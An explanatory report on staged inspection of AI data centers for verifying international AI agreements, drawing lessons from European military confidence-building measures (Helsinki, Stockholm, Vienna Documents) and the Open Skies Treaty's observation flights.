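# Inspecting AI data centers in stages: lessons from arms-control confidence-building measures

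## What inspecting an AI data center would mean

An AI data center is a building or campus that holds the specialized processors companies and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence models. A state that opens one to inspection lets a foreign government or an international body check facts about it, such as how many processors it holds or what they are computing. There are precedents in arms control, where rival states have let each other's officers watch military exercises and count missiles. Researchers began to work out a version for AI in some detail only around 2024.

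Two rival states may each prefer limiting some dangerous kind of AI together to racing toward it, but each would fare worst if it held back alone. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) likens this to the prisoner's dilemma, since the states cannot reach the agreement both want while neither can see whether the other is keeping it. US Vice President Vance raised the same worry when asked about pausing dangerous AI development. He said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too (quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026).

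Inspectors could supply the missing information, but they would also learn other things. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls the talks of early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests, when the United States asked for seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. An inspection could help distinguish a test from an earthquake, but it was also a chance to spy. The talks did not produce a complete ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests. At a data center, Daley argues, a monitor who asks about chip numbers, network traffic and workloads could learn how quickly a state can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks lie, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organizes its most valuable process. He adds that inspection depends on an interest in restraint, which it cannot create. A government that expects a lasting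 and decisive advantage from being first has little reason to allow inspections.

### Inside the building

The sites are large. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has a database of 99 AI data centers whose power demand ranges from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000, which is as much as a mid-sized city uses. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cost of OpenAI's Abilene site at $32 billion and its area at more than 450 soccer fields.

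An AI data center has halls filled with rows of racks, cabinets about the size of a fridge. Each rack holds servers, which contain the AI chips, processors built for the calculations that train and run models. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* reports up to 72 Nvidia chips per rack at Microsoft's newest sites. At 72 per rack, 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 racks. The site also contains ordinary processors, storage, switches, management machines, and equipment for power and cooling. Epoch AI estimates that less than half of a site's electricity goes to the AI chips themselves, so a meter at the fence measures a good deal besides computation. The cooling equipment is the easiest part for outsiders to see, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes it as the main feature that distinguishes a data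 center from other large buildings on a satellite image.

The network matters to an inspector as much as the chips do. Training a large model spreads one calculation over thousands of chips, which must exchange results constantly. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes a Wisconsin data center with racks on two floors, connected between floors as well as within them. A separate link, called the north-south uplink, carries all traffic between the clusters of chips and the outside world, so the *Fingerprinting* paper proposes to monitor it. Some sites also have dedicated lines to one another. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites that all work on a single job, so an inspector in one building may see only a fraction of a training run.

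A visitor walking through the hall would see cabinets, cables and pipes, but not the models and data inside the machines. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. During training, the weights sit in the chips' memory, and the operator saves copies to storage. Afterwards, copies sit on the servers that answer users, which also process customers' questions and documents. Training data and code are in the same building or in a storage building next door. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from the newsletter amodo, lists what a host would want to withhold: weights, training and customer data, the question sets used to evaluate models, and details of the infrastructure unrelated to the claim under inspection. A walk through the hall would mainly risk exposing the infrastructure details, while a connection to the servers could expose everything on the list.

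### Three promises and the access each one needs

A state could promise that its AI chips are where it says they are, that no large training run is under way without notice, or that a developer tested a given model before releasing it. Checking each promise would require quite different access, though people often discuss them together as "AI verification".

A promise about where chips are is the easiest to check, because chips are physical objects. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that computing hardware can be detected and counted, while data and algorithms are easily copied. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that chips carry unique identifiers, which inspectors would compare with the owner's inventory. Inspectors would need to enter the halls and open some racks, but would not need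 to read any code. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) includes a check that requires no entry. It estimates a chip's location from the delay in its replies to trusted servers.

The hard part is finding undeclared chips outside the inspected building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so a government with spies and its own satellites should do better, but it is unclear how much better, especially for small sites.

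**Whether a large training run is under way.** Training creates or changes a model; inference runs a finished model to produce answers. Many proposed agreements set a threshold for training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of the calculation. If a site has *N* chips, each able to perform *r* operations a second, and it uses a fraction *u* of that capacity over *t* seconds, the total is

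*C = N × r × u × t*

An inspector who counts chips and notes their model learns *N* and *r*, but not the other quantities or whether all the operations served one run. If 10,000 chips each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days, roughly the size of the largest training runs as of 2024, according to Wasil and colleagues. The same chips could instead spend those 29 days answering customers, and a visitor in the aisle would have difficulty telling which they were doing.

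Checking this promise requires evidence about the workload, the computing job that the chips are performing. Wasil and colleagues concede that site inspections could probably expose an unauthorized run only if the chips kept activity logs. Other possible sources of evidence are power readings, network taps and repeating declared calculations, all of which come much closer to revealing a laboratory's trade secrets than a chip count does. Harack and colleagues doubt that spying could instead give steady access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centers. Proving that no run took place is also harder than proving that one did, because the host must account for all the time of all its chips rather than offer evidence of a single run.

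**Whether a developer tested a given model.** The building hardly matters for this question, because a model is a set of files that can run in many buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must measure how far a new model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and must deal with unmanageable risks before large-scale release. To check compliance, an inspecting party has to know that the tests ran on this model, that the results are genuine, and that the model in service is the same one.

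In this case, the host wants to protect the model's weights, and the inspecting party may want to keep its test questions secret so that the developer cannot train the model to pass them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a partial solution called confidential computing, which is a feature of recent chips. The two parties agree on a program that both can read, each enters data that the other cannot see, and both receive only the result. The Board doubts that this protection would withstand every attack a state could mount. Wasil and colleagues (2024) left the checking of model tests to future work.

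### How confidence-building reached AI

States can agree to inspections without agreeing to limit anything. A confidence- and security-building measure (CSBM, or CBM in much of the AI literature) is an agreed step, such as giving notice of exercises or accepting observers, that makes military activity more predictable without limiting forces. Arms limitation, by contrast, obliges states to give something up. Horowitz and Scharre applied this distinction to AI in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington. They sorted confidence-building measures into four groups: sharing information, admitting inspectors and observers, "rules of the road" for military operations, and limits on readiness and operations. The last group overlaps somewhat with arms limitation. Their Cold War examples include the 1963 hotline between Washington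 and Moscow and the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. The Helsinki conference of 1975 formalized the concept, and further European measures followed, up to the Vienna Document, under which states inspect one another's armies.

The distinction changes what a visit is for. If one government invites another's engineers to tour a data center while no limit on AI is in force, the guests learn something about its size and purpose, and little is lost if they learn little. If the two governments have banned training runs above some threshold, the same tour becomes part of verification, which means checking, by agreed or national means, whether another party keeps its commitments. The tour must then work even if the host is cheating. Wasil and colleagues assume throughout that the host may be, and they ask that a method give warning reliably and before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage,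 neither of which a courtesy tour would do.

Early work on confidence-building measures for AI focused on military uses. Horowitz had already proposed such measures with Kahn and Mahoney in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The 2021 report dealt with accidents and inadvertent war. Among other things, it suggested that states publish how they test military AI and agree on rules for encounters between autonomous ships and aircraft. Such rules were attractive partly because other states could observe a drone's behavior even though they could not inspect its code.

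Two years later, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop that applied the idea to foundation models, general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), recommended hotlines, the sharing of incident reports, published descriptions of models and their limits, labels for AI-generated content, joint exercises, and shared datasets and tests. A short passage on verification mentioned the Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly over one another's territory, and noted that efforts to detect misuse had concentrated on hardware because software spreads too easily. It also warned that better algorithms and freely available models would make controls on hardware insufficient. The list of measures has lasted less well than the argument for starting small,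 which is that states that distrust one another can try a voluntary measure, change it or drop it, and build formal rules on whatever works.

From 2024, researchers turned their attention to data centers themselves. Wasil and colleagues included site inspections among ten methods for detecting unauthorized training and facilities. By July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten had compared eight detailed proposals for international agreements, seven of which included on-site inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now and as the method with the strongest precedent, though it is labor-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint study in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). Their governments were moving ahead with a formal dialogue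 at the time, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

Most of this newer work is about how to verify an agreement, while the older work was about what states that distrusted each other could do before any agreement existed. Opening data centers gradually would combine the two approaches, and a few authors have sketched how this might be done. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes trial inspections the fifth phase of a longer plan and limits them to the largest clusters, and perhaps to randomly chosen racks.

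### Terms and stages

The *host* is the state whose site receives the visit, and the *inspecting party* is the state or body that sends the inspectors. A *declaration* is a party's own statement of what it has and where. A *passive quota* is the number of inspections or overflights that a host must accept in a given period.

*National technical means* are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, which it can use without entering another state's territory. Wasil and colleagues extend the term to whistleblowers, customs records and financial intelligence, but here it has the narrower meaning.

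*Managed access* means inspectors enter under rules that let the host shield secrets, for example by covering equipment, but still let the inspectors find out what they need to know. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), applies a similar idea to sensitive sites, where foreign inspectors would get less physical access and inspections would rely more on automated checks.

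The table divides access into five stages. The division is this reference's own arrangement, not a scheme that states have agreed.

| Stage | What the parties do | What the host gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declarations and outside observation | Parties list their data centers; others compare the lists with satellite images, power data and public records | Silence about what it has |
| 2. Invited visits | The host chooses the time and route and escorts foreign visitors | A closed door |
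| 3. Short-notice inspections | The inspecting party chooses a declared site, within a quota, and may count chips | Control over timing and choice of site |
| 4. Permanent presence | Cameras, seals or resident inspectors watch what enters and leaves a site | Unobserved periods |
| 5. Monitoring of computation | Sensors, network taps or repeated calculations check what the chips are doing | Some of the privacy of its workloads |

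Stage 4 already has a fairly concrete form. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart propose that both sides watch the entrances through which chips pass, and that cameras monitor the chips to catch anyone who removes or alters them.

States do not have to follow the stages in order. Two governments that care only about model testing might go straight to some of the stage 5 tools without counting chips. A higher stage also does not make a lower one unnecessary, since resident inspectors at a declared site learn nothing about a site missing from the list.

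## European military inspections, 1975 to the present

In 1975, 35 states from both sides of the Cold War signed the Helsinki Final Act, in which they agreed, among other things, to notify one another of large military exercises. In 1986 they agreed to let foreign officers in to check those notifications. Darilek (1998), in *East–West Confidence-Building*, traces the custom of hosting foreign guests at exercises to the years before the First World War, and adds that the Versailles treaty provided for inspections in defeated Germany at six days' notice. At Helsinki neither side had defeated the other, so any access required consent.

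Both alliances feared a surprise attack under cover of an exercise, and both feared that the other would mistake a real exercise for an attack. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) grew out of the Helsinki conference and looks after the agreements today. In June 2026 it gave the example of Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that the Soviet side misread as possible cover for a nuclear strike. But the rules that states later adopted would probably not have required anyone to announce Able Archer, because they apply to troops and tanks in the field and the exercise mainly rehearsed command procedures.

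### How access grew

The Helsinki measures were a small addition to an agreement about borders, principles and human rights. *Success or Failure?* (Lachowski and Rotfeld, 2002) suggests that diplomats included them at first mainly to justify the word "security" in the conference's name. States would voluntarily announce maneuvers of more than 25,000 troops 21 days ahead, and could invite observers. On Soviet territory, the measures covered only a strip 250 kilometers deep along the European border. Moscow accepted even this reluctantly, because it had the larger conventional forces in Europe and would have preferred to discuss such measures after troop cuts.

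The next conference opened in Stockholm in January 1984, and within a week NATO had proposed on-site inspections. The delegations spent about a year and a half arguing over what the conference was for. In September 1986 they agreed on measures that were "politically binding", meaning that governments committed themselves to one another without signing a treaty. The measures now applied from the Atlantic to the Urals, and no state could refuse an inspection unless it had already accepted its quota. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, the Soviet Union had never before accepted automatic inspection of conventional forces deep inside its territory. At the hearing *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence and Security Building Measures*, held little more than a week after the agreement, the chairman of the US Helsinki Commission called the step historic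 and promised to watch whether and how states carried it out.

Four years later the *Vienna Document 1990* of the CSCE (renamed the OSCE in 1995) added a yearly exchange of data. Every December each state would list its land formations and combat units down to the brigade or regiment, with each one's headquarters location, authorized strength and numbers of tanks, artillery pieces and other major weapons. Other states could then visit a listed unit to check the entry. States could also ask about unusual troop movements, and the state in question had to reply within 48 hours. According to Lachowski and Rotfeld, the document also allowed any state to inspect any other, a change the Soviet Union's allies had requested.

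The table sets out the main terms at each step.

| Step | Exercises to announce | Notice | Right to inspect | Host's yearly quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1975 | More than 25,000 troops (voluntary) | 21 days | None | None |
| Stockholm, 1986 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days | Inspection of an area that the inspecting party chooses | 3 inspections |
| Vienna, 1990 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days | The same, plus evaluation visits to declared units | 3 inspections; 1 evaluation visit per 60 units, up to 15 |
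| Vienna, 1992 | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | 42 days | As in 1990 | As in 1990 |
| Vienna, 1994, 1999 and 2011 | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armored combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces | 42 days | As in 1990 | As in 1990 |

Nearly all the growth in access came between 1986 and 1990. Later versions included the new Central Asian states, lowered the thresholds, called for more detail on defense plans and encouraged neighbors to agree on extra measures, but the inspection quota stayed at three. States considered more than 100 new proposals between 1997 and 1999 and adopted little of substance. Lachowski and Rotfeld concluded that the process in its traditional form had largely reached an impasse.

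### One inspection and one evaluation visit

Suppose Latvia wants to inspect an area of western Russia. Under the 2011 text, it sends a request between 36 hours and five days before its team expects to arrive. The request specifies the area, which can be as large as an army-level exercise would need. Russia has 24 hours to answer. It may decline if it has already accepted three inspections that year, or one from Latvia; otherwise it is supposed to agree.

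The team has up to four inspectors and can spend 48 hours in the area. They can survey it from the ground, the air or both, always with Russian escorts, and they bring their own maps, cameras, binoculars and dictaphones. Local commanders brief them. The host can keep them out of sensitive points and defense installations, and from going inside ships, aircraft and military vehicles. It should keep closed areas few and small, and must not use them to hide an exercise that it should have announced. Afterwards, Latvia sends a report to all the participating states.

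In an evaluation visit, the visiting state checks only whether a unit matches its entry in the December data. It picks a unit from the list and gives at least five days' notice, and the host replies within 48 hours. A small team then spends a working day at the unit's normal base, where the commander briefs them on its personnel and major weapons and they can look at the equipment. Here too the host can withhold access to sensitive facilities. A country that lists 150 units has to accept three such visits a year. Visitors see about one unit in 60 each year, or a smaller share in the largest armies because no country has to accept more than 15 visits, but the host does not know in advance which unit they will choose.

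The same documents also provide for a much less intrusive kind of visit. Each state with combat aircraft invites the others to an air base for at least 24 hours, but it need not do so more than once in five years. The host picks the base, sets the program and usually admits two visitors from each country. In this report, these visits belong to stage 2, and the inspections and evaluations belong to stage 3.

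### The first inspections and the routine that followed

American officers made the first inspection under the Stockholm rules in late August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Soviet inspectors were visiting NATO exercises by that autumn. The negotiators had written detailed rules that covered even the inspectors' board and lodging. Schärli, who took part in the negotiations, later looked at 18 inspections under the Stockholm Document. The official reports suggested that the parties had meant to follow the rules in all 18, but he had also heard occasional rumors that some teams or hosts had followed the letter of the agreement more closely than its spirit. Official reports may understate friction, since a government that wanted the arrangement to last had reason to leave out small quarrels.

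The number of inspections that followed is hard to establish. The article *Vienna Document* on Kris Yotam's wiki, citing an inspection-readiness program of the US Defense Department, gives a yearly average of 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits for 1992 to 2012. Wallner (1997), in *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements*, lists only 12 area inspections in 1993, 20 in 1994 and 23 in 1995, along with 60 evaluation visits in 1995. For the average of 90 to hold, the other 18 years would have to average slightly more than 100 inspections.

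The OSCE's *Meeting of the Heads of Verification Centres*, an announcement issued while the 1999 text was in force, put the total for both kinds of visit at about 150 a year. Visits therefore most likely started slowly and became frequent in the 2000s, so the long-run average describes neither period well.

Wallner found that Western states made most use of evaluation visits, while smaller countries, especially former Soviet republics, lacked the money and staff to use their rights. Some of them probably also doubted that the visits were worth the expense. He also noticed that area inspections were replacing older measures, because armies had shrunk and hardly any states were holding exercises large enough to announce.

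In a late example, Russian officers inspected an area around the American training grounds at Grafenwöhr in Bavaria on December 21 and 22, 2021. The US Army command in Europe had last hosted a Vienna Document visit to a military facility in 2018. According to the U.S. Army Europe and Africa's *U.S. hosts Russia for a Vienna Document 2011 specified area inspection* (2021), the officers received briefings on a cavalry regiment, an artillery brigade, an aviation brigade and a training center. They also toured the firing ranges and flew over two training areas and a barracks. Such a team can learn which units are present, roughly how large they are and whether they seem to be preparing to move, but not what their commanders intend to do next month.

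The pandemic then interrupted inspections. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) reports that numerous states had hosted no physical inspections since 2020, "allegedly" because of COVID-19. Governments continued to exchange data electronically, which didn't require access to military sites.

### What the rules left out

The documents mostly concern armies. They cover ships and aircraft that support a land exercise, a landing or a parachute drop, but they do not cover purely naval exercises, however large. Russia proposed naval measures in the 1990s without success. Russian territory beyond the Urals is outside the zone.

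A state could also stay below the thresholds. Under the 1990 text, forces counted as taking part in one exercise only if they trained in a single activity under a single operational command, and if they amounted to a division or at least two brigades. A general staff that wanted to avoid giving notice could run several exercises side by side, under separate commands, and treat each as too small to report. (A developer could try something similar with a limit on the size of training runs.)

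The host must also invite observers if an exercise exceeds a second threshold of 13,000 troops. Russia and Belarus declared about 12,700 troops for the Zapad exercise in 2017. Western governments thought the real number was several times higher, but the total depended heavily on which simultaneous activities one counted as part of Zapad, and the rules gave nobody the authority to decide that.

Another gap is that the 42-day rule does not apply to exercises held without advance notice to the troops involved. The state need only inform the others when the exercise begins. Armies need this exception because they cannot test their readiness if the date has been public for six weeks. But it also means that neighbors hear last about the exercises that most resemble the opening of a surprise attack. Kris Yotam's wiki notes that by late 2020 both Russia and Western countries were holding more of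 these snap exercises, often close to borders.

Russia and NATO each wanted to close such gaps, but never at the same time. Before 2014 Russia made several proposals to modernize the document. The Arms Control Association reports that the United States and its allies showed no interest, mainly because Russia had suspended the separate treaty limiting conventional forces (the CFE Treaty) in 2007. Later in the decade NATO members wanted lower thresholds and more inspections, and Russia replied that NATO must first give up its policy of containment.

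*The Future of the Vienna Document* (Shakirov, 2019), written for a Russian think tank, suggested that Russia could get around the deadlock without any new text by being more open about its snap exercises and inviting full observation of its major ones. In return, it might ask for data on NATO forces that rotate through eastern Europe and for inspections of American missile-defense bases. Russia too wanted information and access that it could not get.

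### Ukraine, 2014 to 2022

In early March 2014, as Russia was taking control of Crimea, Ukraine invited other states to send military representatives. It was entitled to do so under a clause about voluntary visits to dispel concerns, which no state had used before. The OSCE's *What are military facility visits?* explains that the visitors were unarmed and were to report back to all participating states. They tried several times to enter Crimea, but Ukraine no longer controlled the road, and unidentified armed men turned them back.

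States used the ordinary procedures heavily that year. According to an OSCE count cited by Shakirov, by the end of October 2014, 27 states had taken part in 19 verification activities in Ukraine, and 11 states, including Ukraine, had taken part in five in Russia. The imbalance arose partly because a host can refuse visits beyond its quota but may accept as many as it wants. The Swedish analyst Johan Engvall, whom Shakirov quotes, concluded from this case and the 2008 war in Georgia that the document was "essentially a fair-weather" tool. In his view, it rests on trust rather than suspicion or control, and is too weak for a severe crisis.

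Russia still found the rules useful. In April 2015 it used them to send inspectors to Joint Warrior, a NATO exercise off the Scottish coast.

The larger test began in the spring of 2021, when Russia massed troops near Ukraine. On April 9 Ukraine formally asked for an explanation under the mechanism for unusual military activities, and then requested a meeting. Russia did not attend. During a second build-up that winter, Russian officers inspected forces in Latvia, and other Russian officers flew over Grafenwöhr in the same weeks. Latvia planned its own inspection in Russia's Bryansk and Smolensk regions for January 24 to 29, 2022, but Russia refused, citing the pandemic. The Latvian defense minister, Artis Pabriks, called this "a poor excuse" and said it raised the suspicion that Russia had something to hide.

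The last requests came in February. On February 10, the three Baltic states asked Belarus for the numbers of troops, tanks, other forces and aircraft sorties in its joint exercise with Russia. Belarus answered that the exercise was below the reporting threshold. The next day, Ukraine asked Russia about its forces near the border and in occupied Crimea, but Russia did not reply within the 48-hour deadline. The Ukrainian and Belarusian defense ministers then agreed to visit each other's exercises, which the Ukrainian minister welcomed as a positive signal. An emergency meeting followed on February 15, again without Russia. Russia invaded on February 24, partly from Belarus.

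The document failed even though Western governments had information about the build-up, which they could see from space and were describing in public. They wanted Russia to explain its purpose, but the procedures could only put the question on record and set a deadline for an answer. Russia's neighbors learned something from its silence, and from its refusal of the Latvian team while its own inspectors traveled, but Russia faced no penalty for either. The European Leadership Network (2025) similarly describes the annual meeting at which states discuss their compliance with the document as effective for review but limited in enforcement.

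### The document in 2026

The 2011 version of the Vienna Document is still in force for all 57 participating states, including Russia and Ukraine. According to the OSCE's *Key documents* page, states are supposed to hold a special meeting at least every five years to reissue the text, but the page still lists the 2011 version. In December 2020, 43 states called for an update, but it was not adopted because decisions need every state's consent.

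Governments have not given up on the Vienna Document entirely. DTRA, the American agency that handles inspections, still rehearses Vienna Document visits with US Air Force units. The State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023) examined the conduct of Russia, Belarus and four other states under the document, and the 2024 edition covered Russia again. The OSCE's 57 states also agreed by consensus to hold its annual security conference in June 2026. The procedures remain, although the confidence they were meant to build is gone. If a new government in Moscow or a settlement in Ukraine improved relations, the procedures would at least already be written, but it is hard to say how useful they would be.

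### Did the measures create trust?

Anyone who wants to copy this sequence for another technology needs to know whether opening up made the rivals trust each other, or they opened up because they had already begun to trust each other.

In her preface to Lachowski (2004), *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe*, Alyson Bailes, then director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, credited the measures with easing tension between the blocs in the 1970s and 1980s and with helping the Soviet Union and its alliance end without military incident. Lachowski and Rotfeld also call the European experience a success. They contrast the formal talks on cutting forces in central Europe, which ran from 1973 to 1987 and "fizzled out", with the modest measures from Helsinki, which survived, grew and prepared the way for more substantial steps. A decade later, von Arx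 wrote in *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control* that the measures and the treaties around them had created a "culture of openness and transparency" between states.

In his own book, Lachowski is more doubtful about cause and effect. He allows in a footnote that the measures may have been a catalyst for the 1990 treaty that cut conventional forces, but he attributes the treaty to political change and the peaceful revolutions in the Soviet Union and eastern Europe.

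The dates suggest that the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection more because its government had changed than because the proposal had. When President Eisenhower proposed mutual aerial inspection in 1955, the Soviet Union dismissed it as an attempt to legitimize espionage. NATO proposed on-site inspection at Stockholm in January 1984, without success. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, and by September 1986 the Soviet Union had accepted it. The inspections also cannot explain much of what followed, because so few took place before the Berlin Wall fell in 1989.

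However, a rival can evidently make a real concession on openness without a thaw in relations. As early as February 1981, when relations were bad and Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev agreed to extend the measures to the Urals. But he was conceding the area in which states would announce exercises, which is much easier to accept than foreign officers with cameras.

Wallner, writing after the wars in Yugoslavia, disputed the claim on different grounds. He argued that the Vienna Documents and the treaties of the early 1990s had proved largely ineffective against the conflicts Europe actually had. They had not prevented the Yugoslav war and had done no better in the Caucasus. He thought even the visible successes owed little to the agreements, since European armies had cut well over a million troops mainly because governments were short of money. He wrote that implementation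 was "not an end in itself". A few years later, Lachowski and Rotfeld conceded much of this, acknowledging that states were spending heavily on data and inspections that would have reassured everyone during the Cold War but did little to head off a crisis like Chechnya.

Defenders reply that Wallner expected the measures to achieve something they were not designed for. They were meant to keep two alliances, neither of which wanted a war, from starting one by mistake. They had no means of stopping a government that had decided to fight, or a civil war in which one side was not a state.

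The answer is fair within limits, but it makes the measures hard to fault, since any war can then count as outside their purpose. It also leaves the larger claim about trust with little support. If trust grew as visits accumulated, relations should have been strongest in the later 2000s, when states were making around 150 visits a year. Russia suspended the CFE Treaty and went to war with Georgia in roughly those years. Relations might have soured faster without the visits, but there is no comparable case without them to test this.

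Bosnia is the best evidence that inspection can come before trust. In 1996, months after the war ended, soldiers from the former warring sides began to inspect one another's military sites under the Dayton peace accords. The sides also agreed on limits for tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons, and had destroyed more than 6,500 of these weapons by November 1997. By 2026 the OSCE had counted over 830 inspections and more than 10,000 destroyed weapons, and it concludes that verified transparency "does not require trust to begin". The four states now involved took over the whole process in 2014. But at the start the parties had help that two nuclear powers could not expect. Lachowski and Rotfeld point out that the Bosnian measures operated under the protection of foreign troops. OSCE officials also coordinated the inspections and mediated when political disputes threatened to stop them.

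## Observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty

Members of the Open Skies Treaty may fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's entire territory, at short notice and up to a yearly quota. NATO members and former Warsaw Pact states signed it in 1992, and it took effect in 2002. A flight combines the outside view of stage 1 with the short notice and quota of stage 3. The inspecting party sees only what is visible from the air, but the host cannot choose the day or the route.

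### From 1955 to 2002

Neither superpower had a satellite when Moscow refused Eisenhower's 1955 offer of mutual aerial inspection. By the time President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989, each superpower was photographing the other from orbit, so the two sides could learn much less from aerial pictures.

In January 1990 a Canadian military transport flew over Hungary to test the procedures for observation flights, and NATO and the Warsaw Pact began negotiating the treaty the next month. While those talks dragged on, Hungary and Romania, neighbors at odds over the Hungarian minority in Romania, signed their own agreement in 1991 and began flying over each other's territory.

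The larger treaty was ready in March 1992 but did not take effect for almost ten years. According to the official text in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), it first needed 20 ratifications, including one from every state that had to accept eight or more flights a year. Any one of those states could therefore delay it. The last ratifications it needed, from Russia and Belarus, came in November 2001.

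### One flight, step by step

Before the United States could photograph bases in Siberia in 2010, it needed a share of Russia's passive quota, the number of observation flights Russia had to accept each year. These quotas depended loosely on a country's size. The United States had to accept 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus together, while Germany and France had to accept 12 each and Portugal two. No state could make more flights than it had to accept, or use more than half of another state's quota. The members decided by consensus how to distribute each year's flights.

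The American team gave at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival. The notice listed the team, the aircraft and the approximate length of the flight, but not the route. Russia had 24 hours to reply and could insist that the Americans use a Russian aircraft.

If the Americans brought their own aircraft, Russian inspectors first checked that the sensors were still covered, so that the crew could not have taken pictures on the way in. The crew could remove the covers only from outside the aircraft. According to the treaty's annexes in *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances*, a copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, up to ten inspectors then had eight hours to search the aircraft for unauthorized equipment. They could use X-ray and ultrasound devices and video probes, and ask for a test flight of up to two hours.

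The Americans had to submit their route at least 24 hours before takeoff. Russia had four hours to accept it or propose changes because of weather, airfield conditions or a breach of the rules, but no change could put any place off limits. If the route crossed restricted airspace, Russia had to stop or coordinate the dangerous activity there, or suggest another altitude, route or time. The aircraft had to fly straight from point to point and could not circle over a site. Flights could cover 5,000 to 6,500 kilometers from Russian airfields and 1,200 kilometers from German ones.

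American flights over Russia usually carried at least two Russian monitors and an interpreter, plus one monitor for each sensor console. The monitors could enter the cockpit, listen to the radio and watch the sensors at work. The crew could not transmit images during the flight or carry equipment for intercepting signals. After landing, the two sides jointly sealed the film. The Americans kept the original negative, Russia received a complete copy, and any other treaty member could request one. The American team had 96 hours from its arrival to complete the flight.

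The host had three days' notice of the observers' arrival and one day's notice of where they would look. A commander could use that day to move vehicles under a roof or put off a test, but could not hide a runway or a new barracks.

### How certification limited the images

The treaty permits four types of sensor and limits the ground resolution of each. Ground resolution is the smallest distance between two objects at which an image still shows them as separate. Every sensor must also be commercially available to all members.

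| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed | 2002 to 2005 | From 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still cameras | 30 cm | Allowed; the only sensors a host's aircraft had to carry | Allowed |
| Video cameras | 30 cm | Allowed | Allowed; a host's aircraft must carry them |
| Infrared line scanners | 50 cm | Only if both sides agreed | Allowed; a host's aircraft must carry one |
| Imaging radar | 3 m | Allowed | Allowed; a host's aircraft must carry one |

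At an image resolution of 30 centimeters, an analyst can identify artillery, fighter aircraft and armored vehicles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*.

A camera's resolution depends on how high it is when it takes a picture, so the negotiators controlled the height. Before a new type of aircraft could make observation flights, other members could send up to 40 experts to examine it, with at most four from any one country. The experts had access to the entire aircraft, and the owner had to open panels if they needed to see a sensor. The aircraft then flew over a target on the ground painted with black and white bars of different widths. The narrowest bar the experts could distinguish on the negative gave the resolution.

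Resolution gets coarser roughly in proportion to height. If a camera at height *h* can just separate bars *b* centimeters wide, the lowest height at which it may operate is about

*H* = *h* × 30 / *b*

A camera that can tell apart 20-centimeter bars from 2,000 meters would have to stay above about 3,000 meters, though the actual method also accounted for the target's contrast. That minimum height then applied to every flight by that type of aircraft, and the host's monitors could check the altitude on the instruments. If bad weather forced the aircraft lower, the monitors could have the camera switched off. If the experts disagreed about the results, the aircraft could not make observation flights until they agreed.

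The host country could test the cameras beforehand, search the aircraft on arrival and watch the altimeter, so it did not have to rely on a promise that its visitors would blur their pictures or look away. These checks took a great deal of work for a few photographs, but they let rivals admit each other's cameras without trusting their operators.

### What the treaty phased in

The Open Skies negotiators wrote the later steps into the treaty, whereas states had to negotiate each new version of the Vienna Document. Article XVIII set a first phase that ran from the treaty's entry into force until the end of the third following year, 2005. During that phase, members could not use infrared scanners without the host's agreement, and a host that supplied the aircraft needed only one panoramic camera or a pair of framing cameras on board.

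Quotas, the number of flights a state had to accept each year, grew on the same schedule. In the first phase, each state had to accept 75% of its full quota, rounded down, so the United States had to accept 31 flights instead of 42 and Germany nine instead of 12. From 2006, a state had to accept its full quota if others requested it. The first distribution of flights stayed below even the lower limits. Other members received 28 flights a year over Russia and Belarus, while Russia and Belarus received the only four over the United States.

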